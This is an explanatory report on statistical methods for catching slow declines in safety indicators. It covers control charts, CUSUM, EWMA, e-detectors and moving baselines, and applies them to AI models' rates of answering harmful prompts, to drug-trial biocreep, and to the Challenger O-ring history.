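AI developers have used thresholds that look similar. xAI, which makes the Grok models, stated in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025) that it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. In June 2026 it replaced that framework with a version that has no such figure (xAI, 2026), but the old rule helps show what a small test can detect.

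Suppose the test has 100 prompts and the model passes if it answers fewer than five of them. If its true failure rate is 6%, it should fail the test. The binomial formula with 100 trials and a probability of 0.06 gives these chances:

- no failures: 0.2%
- one failure: 1.3%
- two failures: 4.1%
- three failures: 8.6%
- four failures: 13.4%

The total is 27.7%, which is the chance that a model worse than the limit still passes. That chance falls to 9% at a true rate of 8%, and to about 2% at a true rate of 10%. The test also wrongly fails a model with a true rate of 3%, well within the limit, 18% of the time.

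This matters for a slow decline because the rate passes through the region just above the limit, where the test is weakest. A model that gets worse by one percentage point with each release could go from 4% to 5% to 6% and, with luck, pass all three tests. The developer can also raise the chance of a lucky pass without meaning to. If it reruns a failed test with new prompts and accepts a pass on either attempt, the 6% model passes 48% of the time. Developers often have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a software fault, but they should decide in advance how to combine the results.

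With 1,000 prompts and the same 5% limit, the 6% model passes only about 8% of the time. But a larger test only makes it easier to see that a model has crossed the limit. If the model's true rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, it still takes 40 months to reach 5%, however many prompts the developer uses.

### When waiting for the threshold is good enough

If a slow decline continues, a threshold rule will eventually change the light, but only once the indicator has worsened from its starting level to the threshold. Noise can make the change come earlier or later, and a rolling average delays it further.

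A threshold is good enough if every level inside the green band is safe and the organisation can respond before the indicator gets from the threshold to a dangerous level. Coolant radioactivity in reactors may be an example. The green band ends at half the limit, so if the limit is sound, operators still have time to shut the reactor down when the indicator leaves green. A more sensitive alarm might save the owner money by revealing damaged fuel earlier, but it would add little protection for the public.

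The threshold should be low enough to leave time for a response. Suppose the developer in the worked series considers 5% dangerous, needs a year to build and release a better safeguard, and starts work when the true rate reaches 3%. If the rate rises by 0.1 points a month, it will be 4.2% when the safeguard is ready, but if it rises by 0.2 points a month, it will already have passed the dangerous level and reached 5.4%. The threshold should therefore be below the dangerous level by at least the fastest plausible monthly rise multiplied by the number of months needed to respond, plus a margin for noise.

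It is hard to argue that the whole band is safe when the indicator is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. An answer given at a true rate of 2% can do as much damage as one given at 6%, so no rate is low enough for the answers to stop mattering. In the worked series, the wait leads to 190,000 extra answers even if the developer fixes the problem on the day the light turns amber. The developer therefore needs a method that reacts to the change itself, which can signal much earlier on the same readings. *Systemic Risk Surveillance* (2026) describes such a method for financial risk forecasts, which checks the forecasts every trading day but still keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

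## Which methods find a slow decline sooner, and what do they cost?

Control charts set their limits from the indicator's own past. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced them in a memo on 16 May 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Statisticians have since devised control charts that react sooner to small changes, but these give more false alarms or require more complicated calculations.

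### Shewhart's chart

To set up a Shewhart chart, an analyst takes readings from a period when the indicator seems to have been stable and calculates their average, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. The chart has a line at the average and a limit on each side:

upper limit = μ + 3σ

lower limit = μ − 3σ

A reading outside the limits is a signal. If the true level has not changed and the readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall outside by chance, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings. If the true level rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new level. About 2.3% of readings then cross it, and the average run length falls to 44 readings.

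In the worked series, μ is 1.0% and σ is 0.31 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 1.93%. If there were no noise, every reading would equal the true rate. The 10th reading would be 1.9%, inside the limit, and the 11th would be 2.0%, a signal. The traffic light would turn amber ten months later, at the 21st reading.

The lower limit is useful too. If the model suddenly answers far fewer harmful prompts than usual, the safeguards may have improved, but the test may also have broken.

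### Rules about several readings

A Shewhart chart ignores a row of readings that are all a little high. Engineers at the Western Electric Company dealt with this by adding run rules. In NIST's version, the chart signals if any of these things happens on one side of the average:

- one reading is more than 3σ away
- two of the last three readings are more than 2σ away
- four of the last five readings are more than 1σ away
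- eight readings in a row are on that side

ICAO's aviation alert levels are a simplified version of the same idea. Without noise, the worked series triggers the four-of-five rule at the 8th reading, because the 5th to 8th readings (1.4% to 1.7%) are all more than 1σ above the average. That is three months earlier than the plain chart.

The rules also cause many more false alarms. Champ and Woodall (1987), cited by NIST, calculated that the four rules together give a false alarm about every 92 readings, compared with about every 370 for the 3σ limits alone. Some users therefore take the extra signals less seriously, which saves work but loses some of the benefit.

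Another popular rule signals when several readings in a row rise (six in NIST's version). The original Western Electric rules did not include a trend rule, according to Quality Digest. When Davis and Woodall tested the rule on steadily drifting data in 1988, it did little to detect the drift, even though it appears well suited to slow decline. A reader's comment at Quality Digest recalls Woodall saying at a 2001 conference that no statistician uses the rule, but this is hearsay.

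In the worked series, the true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, while the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. A reading is therefore higher than the one before it only about 59% of the time. The rule signals when six successive readings are in rising order, and the chance of that for any given six is a little over 1%. By the 20th reading, the chance that the rule has signalled is at most about one in five. The rule works perfectly on a smooth rising line, which may be why people find it so convincing, but real readings rarely rise that consistently even when the true level does.

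### Charts with a memory

Roberts proposed a chart in 1959 that plots a weighted average of all readings so far, with the most weight on recent ones. It is now called the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. If xₙ is the latest reading, the new average is

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁

starting from z₀ = μ. With λ = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The limits are

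μ ± Lσ √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ] )

where L is a multiplier that the analyst chooses to get an acceptable false-alarm rate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938. After the first few readings, the limits are then about one standard deviation from the average. They can be so close because averaging removes much of the noise. In the worked series without noise, the EWMA narrowly crosses its limit at the 7th reading, when it reaches 1.305% and the limit is 1.297%.

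CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds deviations instead of averaging readings. The analyst first expresses each reading in standard deviations from the average, yₙ = (xₙ − μ)/σ, and then updates a running sum:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

The chart signals when Cₙ exceeds h. Because of the allowance k, only a reading more than k standard deviations above the average increases the sum, so the sum tends to fall when nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that the best k is half the shift to be detected. With that k, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift of that size faster on average. The usual values are k = 0.5, which is best for a shift of one standard deviation, and h = 5. A second sum can detect falls in the indicator in the same way.

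Because the sum can't go below zero, a long period of good readings doesn't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The table shows the upper sum for the worked series, again without noise.

| Reading | Answered prompts | Standard deviations above 1.0% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.97 | 0.61 |
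| 5 | 1.4% | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 1.5% | 1.61 | 2.52 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 1.94 | 3.95 |
| 8 | 1.7% | 2.26 | 5.71 |

The sum passes 5 at the 8th reading and the chart signals, although none of the eight readings alone would trigger a Shewhart chart. With a million harmful requests a month, the decline causes 21,000 extra answers in the seven months before the signal, compared with 45,000 before the Shewhart chart signals and 190,000 before the amber light. Statisticians later ran a related cumulative test on the death records of patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them.

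### Average run lengths after a sudden shift

The next table gives average run lengths from the same textbook chapter. These figures assume that the readings follow a bell curve, the analyst knows μ and σ exactly, and the true level jumps once and then stays there.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
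| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also gives fewer false alarms. EWMA performs almost identically to CUSUM at these settings, so an organisation can choose whichever its staff find easier to explain.

The Shewhart chart is faster only for large shifts. For a shift of three standard deviations, it detects the shift about half a reading sooner, which matters little for a monthly indicator but could matter for a sensor on a machine. According to the textbook chapter, people often run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together for this reason.

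Even CUSUM is slow to detect very small shifts. According to JMP, a maker of statistics software, it takes an average of 139 readings to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation (0.25σ), which is more than 11 years for a monthly indicator. The Shewhart chart takes 281 readings. A developer who wants to detect shifts that small sooner needs more prompts per test. Four times as many prompts halve the standard deviation, so a shift of 0.25σ becomes one of 0.5σ.

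### When the change is gradual

A slow decline has no single jump, so the table above is only a rough guide to it. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, calculated run lengths for steady trends because the published figures described sudden steps, whereas genuine signals may often come from gradual change. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, extended the comparison to Shewhart charts with and without run rules, CUSUM, EWMA and a more general chart.

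Slow drift has still been studied less than sudden shifts. *A DEWMA Based on Linear Prediction*, which studies an EWMA applied twice, says that researchers have not thoroughly examined how well the usual methods detect small trends. It cites a 2012 review in which the statistician Sven Knoth invited others to work on drift. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, provides free software that computes run lengths under drift for EWMA, CUSUM and a related chart, so organisations can do the calculation for their own case.

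How much CUSUM helps depends on the speed of the decline. The table shows when each method would signal in the worked series if the true rate rose at different speeds without noise.

| Rise per month | Shewhart | CUSUM | Amber at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 6th reading | 6th | 11th |
| 0.1 points | 11th | 8th | 21st |
| 0.05 points | 20th | 12th | 41st |
| 0.01 points | 95th | 34th | 201st |

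When the decline is 0.2 points a month, the CUSUM and Shewhart charts signal at the same time, because the readings reach the Shewhart limit before the CUSUM total has had time to build up. When it is 0.01 points a month, CUSUM signals about five years before the Shewhart chart and nearly 14 years before the amber light.

Noise makes these detection dates vary and narrows the gap between the two charts. A single high reading can trigger the Shewhart chart in any month, so in the worked series it has about a 55% chance of signalling by the 8th reading, although the table puts its signal at the 11th. CUSUM has about a 70% chance of signalling by the 8th. At 0.1 points a month, CUSUM's lead is therefore smaller than the three months in the table, and it helps mainly by making very late detections rarer. Both charts are much faster than the traffic light, which has about an even chance of turning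 amber by the 17th reading.

The case for a complicated chart is therefore weaker than one would expect from the run lengths for sudden shifts. In the worked series, a developer that replaces its traffic light with a plain Shewhart chart gets most of the improvement. CUSUM is worth the extra trouble mainly if slower declines matter too. They often do, because a slower decline causes more total harm before it crosses a fixed threshold.

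### Fitting a trend line

An analyst can also fit a straight line through the readings and ask whether its slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain. For readings x₁ to xₙ taken at equal intervals, the slope is

b = Σ(i − ī)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(i − ī)²

where ī and x̄ are the averages of the reading numbers and of the readings. Its standard error, meaning the amount by which noise typically shifts it, is

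σ / √( n(n² − 1)/12 )

The slope's standard error falls quickly as n grows. In the worked series without noise, the slope stays at 0.1, which is 2.1 times its standard error after eight readings and 3.4 times after eleven. The method is therefore about as fast as the charts here, depending on how much evidence the analyst demands.

Fitting a trend line also estimates how fast the indicator is worsening, which helps with planning. If the rate is 1.7% and rising by 0.1 points a month, it will reach 3% in about 13 months unless something changes. *Comparison of Linear Trend on Control Charts* (Cho and Hyeong Lee, 2002) tested ways of estimating a trend on simulated data and found that ordinary line fitting generally did well. Estimates based on CUSUM were the most sensitive to outliers, and the paper recommends EWMA when outliers are common.

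The weakness of a trend line is that its slope depends on where the line starts. If an indicator was stable for five years and began to worsen six months ago, a line through all the readings will be nearly flat. A short window avoids this but contains few readings. The NRC had a related problem with safety system failures because its ten-year window started with unusually good years.

### What the alarms cost

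A developer may track separate indicators for many languages, products and kinds of harm. If it checks 100 indicators monthly on Shewhart charts and nothing is wrong with any of them, it should expect a false alarm about every four months. Adding the run rules raises the rate to slightly more than one a month. With CUSUM charts instead, it should expect one about every five months.

One false alarm every four months seems acceptable if the response is modest. The developer could respond to an alarm by testing the model on 5,000 new prompts. With a sample of that size, a true rate of 1.7% is about five standard errors above 1.0%, so the retest would almost certainly show whether the change was real.

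The time to a first false alarm also varies widely around the average. SigmaXL, another software maker, simulated a CUSUM with an average of about 370 readings between false alarms and found a median of 255, so half of all first false alarms came by reading 255. A few very long waits raised the average. For a Shewhart chart with the same average, about 10% of unchanged indicators give a false alarm within the first 39 readings. A false alarm in the first year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that somebody set up the chart wrongly.

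Small counts make false alarms more frequent than the table of run lengths suggests. Counts of rare events don't follow a bell curve, because they can't fall below zero but are occasionally high. In NIST's example of a count that averages 0.8, the chance of exceeding the upper 3σ limit is 0.9% instead of about 0.1%. In the worked series, the limit of 1.93% means that 20 answered prompts cause a signal. The binomial distribution puts the chance of 20 or more at about 0.33% when the true rate is 1.0%, against 0.135% for one side of a bell curve. Raising the limit to 21 prompts lowers the chance to about 0.15%. The same problem affects CUSUM, and the international standard that iTeh Standards' *Control charts* summarizes includes CUSUM methods for counts as well as measurements.

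Errors in the baseline can do more damage. Suppose the developer estimates the 1.0% from 12 monthly tests. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 points, or 0.29σ. If it is too low by that much, every later reading looks about 0.29σ too high, and CUSUM accumulates the error as it would a small real shift. By JMP's figures, the average wait for a false alarm would fall from 465 readings to less than 139.

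NIST quotes Shewhart's rule of thumb that nobody should call a process stable on fewer than 25 samples of four measurements each. For a monthly indicator, 25 samples take two years, and few AI models stay in service unchanged for that long. A developer can shorten the wait by running several tests a month at the start. It can also widen the limits. In the textbook chapter's example, an analyst who estimates μ and σ from 100 readings has to raise L for the EWMA from 2.938 to 3.384 to be 90% sure of at least the intended run length. According to the chapter, this delays detection of a real shift only slightly.

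After a repair, the analyst may instead want a chart that is more sensitive for a while. Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 to start the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the level is still one standard deviation too high, the chart signals after 6.4 readings on average instead of 10.4. The average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. An AI developer could do this after releasing a new safeguard.

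### Looking again every month

Ordinary statistical tests assume that the analyst looks once. An analyst who applies a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm to new data every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. People who watch a dashboard are also testing repeatedly, usually without thinking of it that way.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effect in a setting close to AI safety monitoring. Many companies use a strong language model as a judge to score their product's outputs, and some check the judge's scores against human ones. Li applied a common 5% test to a rolling window of these comparisons, repeating it with each new observation. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

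CUSUM and the other charts allow for repeated looks because the average run length already includes them. But they need assumptions about how the readings scatter, and these are often doubtful for AI systems, whose users and tasks keep changing. Anytime-valid methods make weaker assumptions, and their guarantee holds no matter how often or why someone looks at the results. Their main tool is the e-process, which is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

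In the worked series, start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet before each prompt that the model will answer it. Whenever the model answers, the stake doubles. Whenever it refuses, the stake is multiplied by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true rate is 1.0%, the bet is exactly fair:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

Ville proved in 1939 that if the bets are fair and the stake starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the betting goes on forever. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that the rate has risen, and the analyst can check it daily without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The prompts don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of an answer never exceeds 1% given everything that came before.

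An ordinary month with 10 answered prompts shrinks a stake of 1 to 0.04. A month with 15 raises it to 1.5, and a month with 20 raises it to 50. The shrinkage is a weakness when a decline starts late or slowly. In the worked series without noise, the first five months reduce the stake to about 0.0002. It has to recover from that before it can signal, and it first exceeds 20 at the 11th reading.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this in *E-detectors* by repeatedly starting new bets. In the worked series, the analyst would start a bet with a stake of 1 every month, keep the old bets running, and add up what all the bets are now worth. If the alarm is set at a total of 500, the average time to a false alarm is at least 500 months. The total is about 80 after the 8th reading and about 1,000 after the 9th, so the e-detector signals at the 9th, one month after CUSUM. That is a short delay,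 given that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't require the readings to follow a bell curve.

The bet in this example works well if the rate rises to about 2%. For other changes, a different bet would grow faster, and nobody knows the size of the change beforehand. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of such methods, explains that an analyst can run a mixture of e-detectors with different bets and keep the same control of false alarms. The mixture detects the change somewhat more slowly than the best single bet would have.

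### Monitoring AI systems in use

Li uses e-processes to tell whether a score is falling because the product got worse or because the judge changed. The company that supplies the judge may update it without notice, so Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that humans have already scored. Changes in the product can't affect these examples, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed.

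In Li's experiments, the method detected a real update of the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 such runs on a second dataset, of text summaries. A standard change detector related to CUSUM stayed within its intended false-alarm limit but detected the update only 8% of the time, and it needed extra data for calibration. These experiments used two datasets of ordinary assistant work and partly artificial drift, so they are better evidence about false alarms than about how soon the method would find a real decline in safety.

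Li also found that when quality fell in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline at any of the three sampling rates tested, while separate monitors for each topic did. A developer that reports a single overall rate could similarly miss a model becoming more willing to help with one kind of crime if its average over all harmful prompts barely moved. Separate monitoring requires more charts, though, so each one needs a stricter limit to keep the total number of false alarms constant.

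Other recent work adapts the statistical methods to language models more generally. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workflow in which a developer scores each completed interaction, estimates how the score normally behaves, and applies a change-detection rule to later scores. A developer can also monitor the level directly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) mentions methods based on confidence sequences, which are ranges for the true level that hold simultaneously at every point in time. A developer could use these ranges to test continuously whether the true rate is still below an agreed limit.

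*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor can have little or no power to detect a change in a direction its score doesn't measure. It proposes a betting method that can adapt what it measures while it runs, and that keeps its guarantee against false alarms because each bet depends only on earlier data. This is promising for unexpected failures, but an organisation would still have to explain an alarm from a measure nobody chose in advance.

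### Control charts in hospitals

People in health care have long argued about whether control charts should replace red-amber-green ratings. In a 2017 article discussed by Lean Blog (2019), Anhøj and Hellesøe, who worked for the health service of Denmark's capital region, call red-amber-green management useless at best and harmful at worst.

One example is a monthly count of one type of incident in mental health care. The target was no more than 10, and the report coloured three months red for exceeding it. On a control chart, every month, including the red ones, was within the limits. Managers who looked for a special cause in each red month would have been reacting to random variation. If the usual number of incidents was too high, they needed to change how the whole service worked.

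Another example is the weekly share of patients with acceptable waiting times at a large hospital. The colours changed from week to week, but a control chart for the whole year flagged only one bad week, at the start of August, when many staff were on holiday.

Managers often told Anhøj and Hellesøe that control charts were too complicated and that they only needed to know whether they had met their targets. The two replied that factories in the 1920s had used the charts with workers who had little schooling. That is a fair answer for Shewhart charts, but it is less convincing for CUSUM, which NIST describes as less intuitive. A hospital board is also unlikely to find e-detectors easy.

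NHS Improvement, which then oversaw England's hospital trusts, cited the article in *Making Data Count*, its guide to presenting performance data. In the study that AHRQ PSNet summarized, Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017) examined board reports from 30 randomly chosen English trusts and found almost no control lines or error bars.

This evidence is stronger on overreaction than on slow decline. The Danish examples show managers responding to noise, but managers get no signal when an indicator declines within the green band. The same chart can help with both problems, but neither the article nor the study of board reports measured whether patients were safer after a hospital switched to it.

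### Stable but unsafe

A control chart doesn't show whether the normal level is acceptable. NIST distinguishes control limits, which show whether a process is behaving consistently, from specification limits, which show whether the product will work as intended. A process can be "in control", meaning predictable, and still perform consistently badly.

Suppose a different model has answered 4% of harmful prompts since its first test. A Shewhart chart based on the model's own record would have its centre at 4% and its upper limit at about 5.9%, so it would rarely signal. The developer's ordinary threshold of 3% would turn the light amber almost every month. Replacing the traffic light with the chart would remove the only warning that this model was unsafe from the start, so the developer needs to keep the threshold and run the chart beside it.

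## What happens when the baseline moves with the decline?

Control charts can detect slow decline because the analyst sets a fixed baseline and compares every later reading with it. Many organisations instead use a moving baseline, which they recalculate from recent readings or take from the previous release of a product. A moving baseline follows the decline, so each reading looks normal compared with the ones just before it.

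### Limits that follow the trend

Suppose the developer in the worked series recalculates its Shewhart limits every month from the previous 12 readings. The true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and those 12 readings are on average 6.5 months old. Once the decline has lasted a year, the current true rate is therefore always 0.65 points above their average, however long the decline goes on. In general, if the rate rises by s points a month and the baseline covers the previous w months, the gap is

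s × (w + 1) / 2

The limits also widen, because the trend spreads out the 12 readings and so increases their standard deviation. By the 21st reading, the true rate is 3.0%. The previous 12 readings average about 2.35% with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which puts the upper limit near 4.15%. The new reading has only a few per cent chance of exceeding that limit. If the developer had kept the limits from before the decline, the upper limit would still be 1.93%, and the chance of exceeding it would be about 98%.

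A chart whose baseline moves with the indicator measures how fast the indicator has changed recently, not its total change. It can therefore miss a slow decline, though it can still detect a sudden jump. ICAO's aviation alert levels have the same weakness because airlines recalculate them from the previous year's readings.

### Comparing each release with the last one

A developer that releases a new model every few months will naturally compare it with the one before. Suppose it tests each release on 1,000 new prompts. The first release has a failure rate of 5%, meaning that it answers 5% of the harmful prompts, and the rate rises by one point per release until the sixth reaches 10%. The developer flags a release if its failure rate is higher than the previous one by more than 1.96 standard errors, a common test of significance. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and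 p₂ is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/1000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1000 )

Near 5% this is about 0.97 points, so the developer needs a difference of about 1.9 points, and about 2.6 points near 10%. Each true step is only one point. The table shows the chance that the developer flags each release, depending on what it compares the release with.

| Release | True failure rate | Flagged against previous release | Flagged against first release |
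|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| 4 | 8% | 13% | 78% |
| 5 | 9% | 12% | 94% |
| 6 | 10% | 12% | 99% |

The true difference between the first release and the sixth is more than four standard errors, which is hard to miss. Comparing each release with the one before it has a little over an even chance of raising at least one flag across the five comparisons. But a flag usually comes from a reading that was high partly by luck. That reading then becomes the baseline for the next release and makes it look better than it is, so the developer may conclude that the problem has gone away.

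A bigger test is of limited help. The developer would need about 8,100 prompts per release to have an 80% chance of flagging the step from 5% to 6%, and about 31,000 to have the same chance if the decline went in half-point steps.

A developer that treats "no significant difference" as "no worse" can also pass more releases by testing them less. With only 200 prompts per release and rates near 5%, a difference would have to exceed 4.3 points before the developer flagged it. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by putting the burden of proof on the new product, but they have also had trouble with moving baselines.

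### Biocreep in drug trials

When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, researchers usually consider it unethical to give patients a placebo, so they often run a non-inferiority trial, in which they try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a small loss of benefit if the new treatment is easier to take or has fewer side effects. But if the new treatment becomes the comparator in the next trial, that trial allows another small loss on top of the first. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes this cycle, which researchers call biocreep.

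*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns about stents and artificial valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation. Many of these trials compared similar devices from different makers, with no clear advantage to justify accepting a loss of efficacy.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to estimate how often biocreep would occur. Each simulated sequence had 11 trials with 500 patients in each group. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had events such as deaths at about 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared the current standard with a new drug whose true effect was chosen at random. The new drug was approved if the data showed with confidence that it kept at least half of the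 standard's benefit. If its estimated benefit was also higher than the standard's, it became the standard for the next trial.

In the simulation, a drug counted as ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if patients on placebo had fewer events than patients on the drug. The table gives the highest error rates under any of the assumptions about new drugs, with 1,000 sequences for each.

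| Setting | Sequences that approved an ineffective drug | Sequences that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| Share of patients who can benefit varies randomly | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
| Share of patients who can benefit falls steadily | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| Share falls, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the comparator | up to 48% | up to 36% |

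When drug effects were constant, biocreep was rare. Under most assumptions about new drugs, about 1% of sequences or fewer included the approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials reduced the risk further. The standard drug's true effect tended to go up and down rather than steadily fall.

The main reason is probably that the approval rule had a hidden fixed baseline. For each new drug, the analysts added its estimated difference from the standard drug to the standard's estimated benefit over placebo, which came from earlier trials. They added up the uncertainties too, so a drug at the end of a long chain needed stronger evidence. When they left out the uncertainty about the standard, they got the very high rates in the last row.

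The rule failed more often when the patients changed. If fewer patients can benefit from this type of drug, the standard drug works less well than it did in the old trials, but the analysts still assume it has its old benefit. Larger trials gave limited protection against this. Even when each trial ran until 500 patients had an event, up to 10.2% of sequences led to the approval of an ineffective drug.

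In the basic simulation, new drugs came from a pool of fixed average quality. In one variation, the pool's average moved with the current standard and stayed slightly below it, as it might if companies developed each drug by modifying the last one. For one set of assumptions, the share of sequences that approved an ineffective drug rose from none to 23%, even with the correct statistics. AI developers often build a release on the previous one, so the reassuring results for constant drug effects may not apply to them.

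A first trial that overestimated its drug's benefit by chance also made it easier for ineffective drugs to be approved later. In one setting where the share of patients who could benefit was shrinking, Everson-Stewart and Emerson compared the 19 sequences that approved an ineffective drug with the rest. The first drug's estimated benefit was higher on average in those 19, which lowered the bar for later drugs. The sample is small, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to any fixed baseline measured only once.

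These error rates cover only drugs with almost no benefit left. The table doesn't count a drug that loses a third of the original benefit, although that is also a slow decline. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) defines biocreep more broadly, to include approvals of drugs with a meaningfully reduced benefit. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the margins researchers choose do not prevent treatment effects from degrading on average.

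Careless trials make biocreep more likely. If patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike and a worse drug looks acceptable. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, a 10% crossover can raise the chance of wrongly accepting a drug from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Mislabelled answers in an AI safety test could similarly hide part of the difference between two releases.

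Researchers have proposed several remedies. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine prevention, recommends tying the margin at least partly to the comparator's original placebo trials. To find how long a treatment should last, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the durations in one trial, instead of running a chain of comparisons in which each shorter course replaces the last. Choosing the best approved drug as the comparator made little difference in the 2010 simulations. The rates of bad approvals were about the same even when investigators picked the comparator that gave a useless drug the best chance.

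### Updates to medical software

Medical software that learns from data can change much faster than drugs. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated rules a regulator could use to approve updates automatically. The software detects a disease, and the regulator judges it by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update passes if the data show it is better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

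In one simulation, the company proposed a series of updates, each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update could pass when compared with the version before it, but two in a row made the software worse on both measures. When the regulator compared updates only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from about 79% to 71.5%. When it compared them with the first version or with every approved version, sensitivity ended at about 78%.

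Comparing updates with only the first version failed in a different simulation, where updates improved at first and then alternated between decline and improvement. The first version was so much worse than the later ones that nearly any update could pass. Sensitivity ended at about 75%, compared with about 80% when the regulator used either the latest approved version or all approved versions. A fixed baseline therefore protects the starting level but not later gains.

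Feng and colleagues preferred to compare each update with all previously approved versions. In one of their policies, a version could also become a new benchmark, but only after it had proved superior to the old one.

These policies delay good updates as well as bad ones. When every proposed update was a large improvement, comparing updates with all approved versions led to about 4 approvals and an average sensitivity of 75.3% over the run, while approving everything led to 19 approvals and an average of 79.0%. The stricter policies also performed poorly when the relative quality of the versions changed over time, and they could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

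### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in one of its two booster rockets failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary ring and a secondary one as backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original acceptable amount of erosion was therefore zero.

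| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How the managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | The top-level review before the next flight did not hear of it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion on two joints | Acceptable, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings, and heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
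| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on a primary ring that never sealed, and 0.032 inches on the secondary ring | A formal constraint on launches, which the project manager then waived for each flight |

The seal erosion in a nozzle joint on flight 51-B was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Engineers thought the leak test before the flight had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, so they raised the pressure for later flights. Sally Ride, a member of the Challenger commission, asked why the failed prediction had not cast doubt on the similar analysis for the other joints.

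Damage became more frequent, but the depth of erosion did not rise steadily. For the type of joint that destroyed Challenger, the 0.053 inches from the second shuttle flight remained the deepest erosion measured on any recovered booster. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights at the original leak-test pressure, 56% after NASA first raised it and 88% after NASA raised it again. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. A simple chart of damaged flights would have shown the increase, but reviewers mainly asked whether new damage was within past experience. By that standard, each damaged ring made later damage more acceptable. The Commission criticised NASA for tracking only anomalies outside the "data base" of earlier flights.

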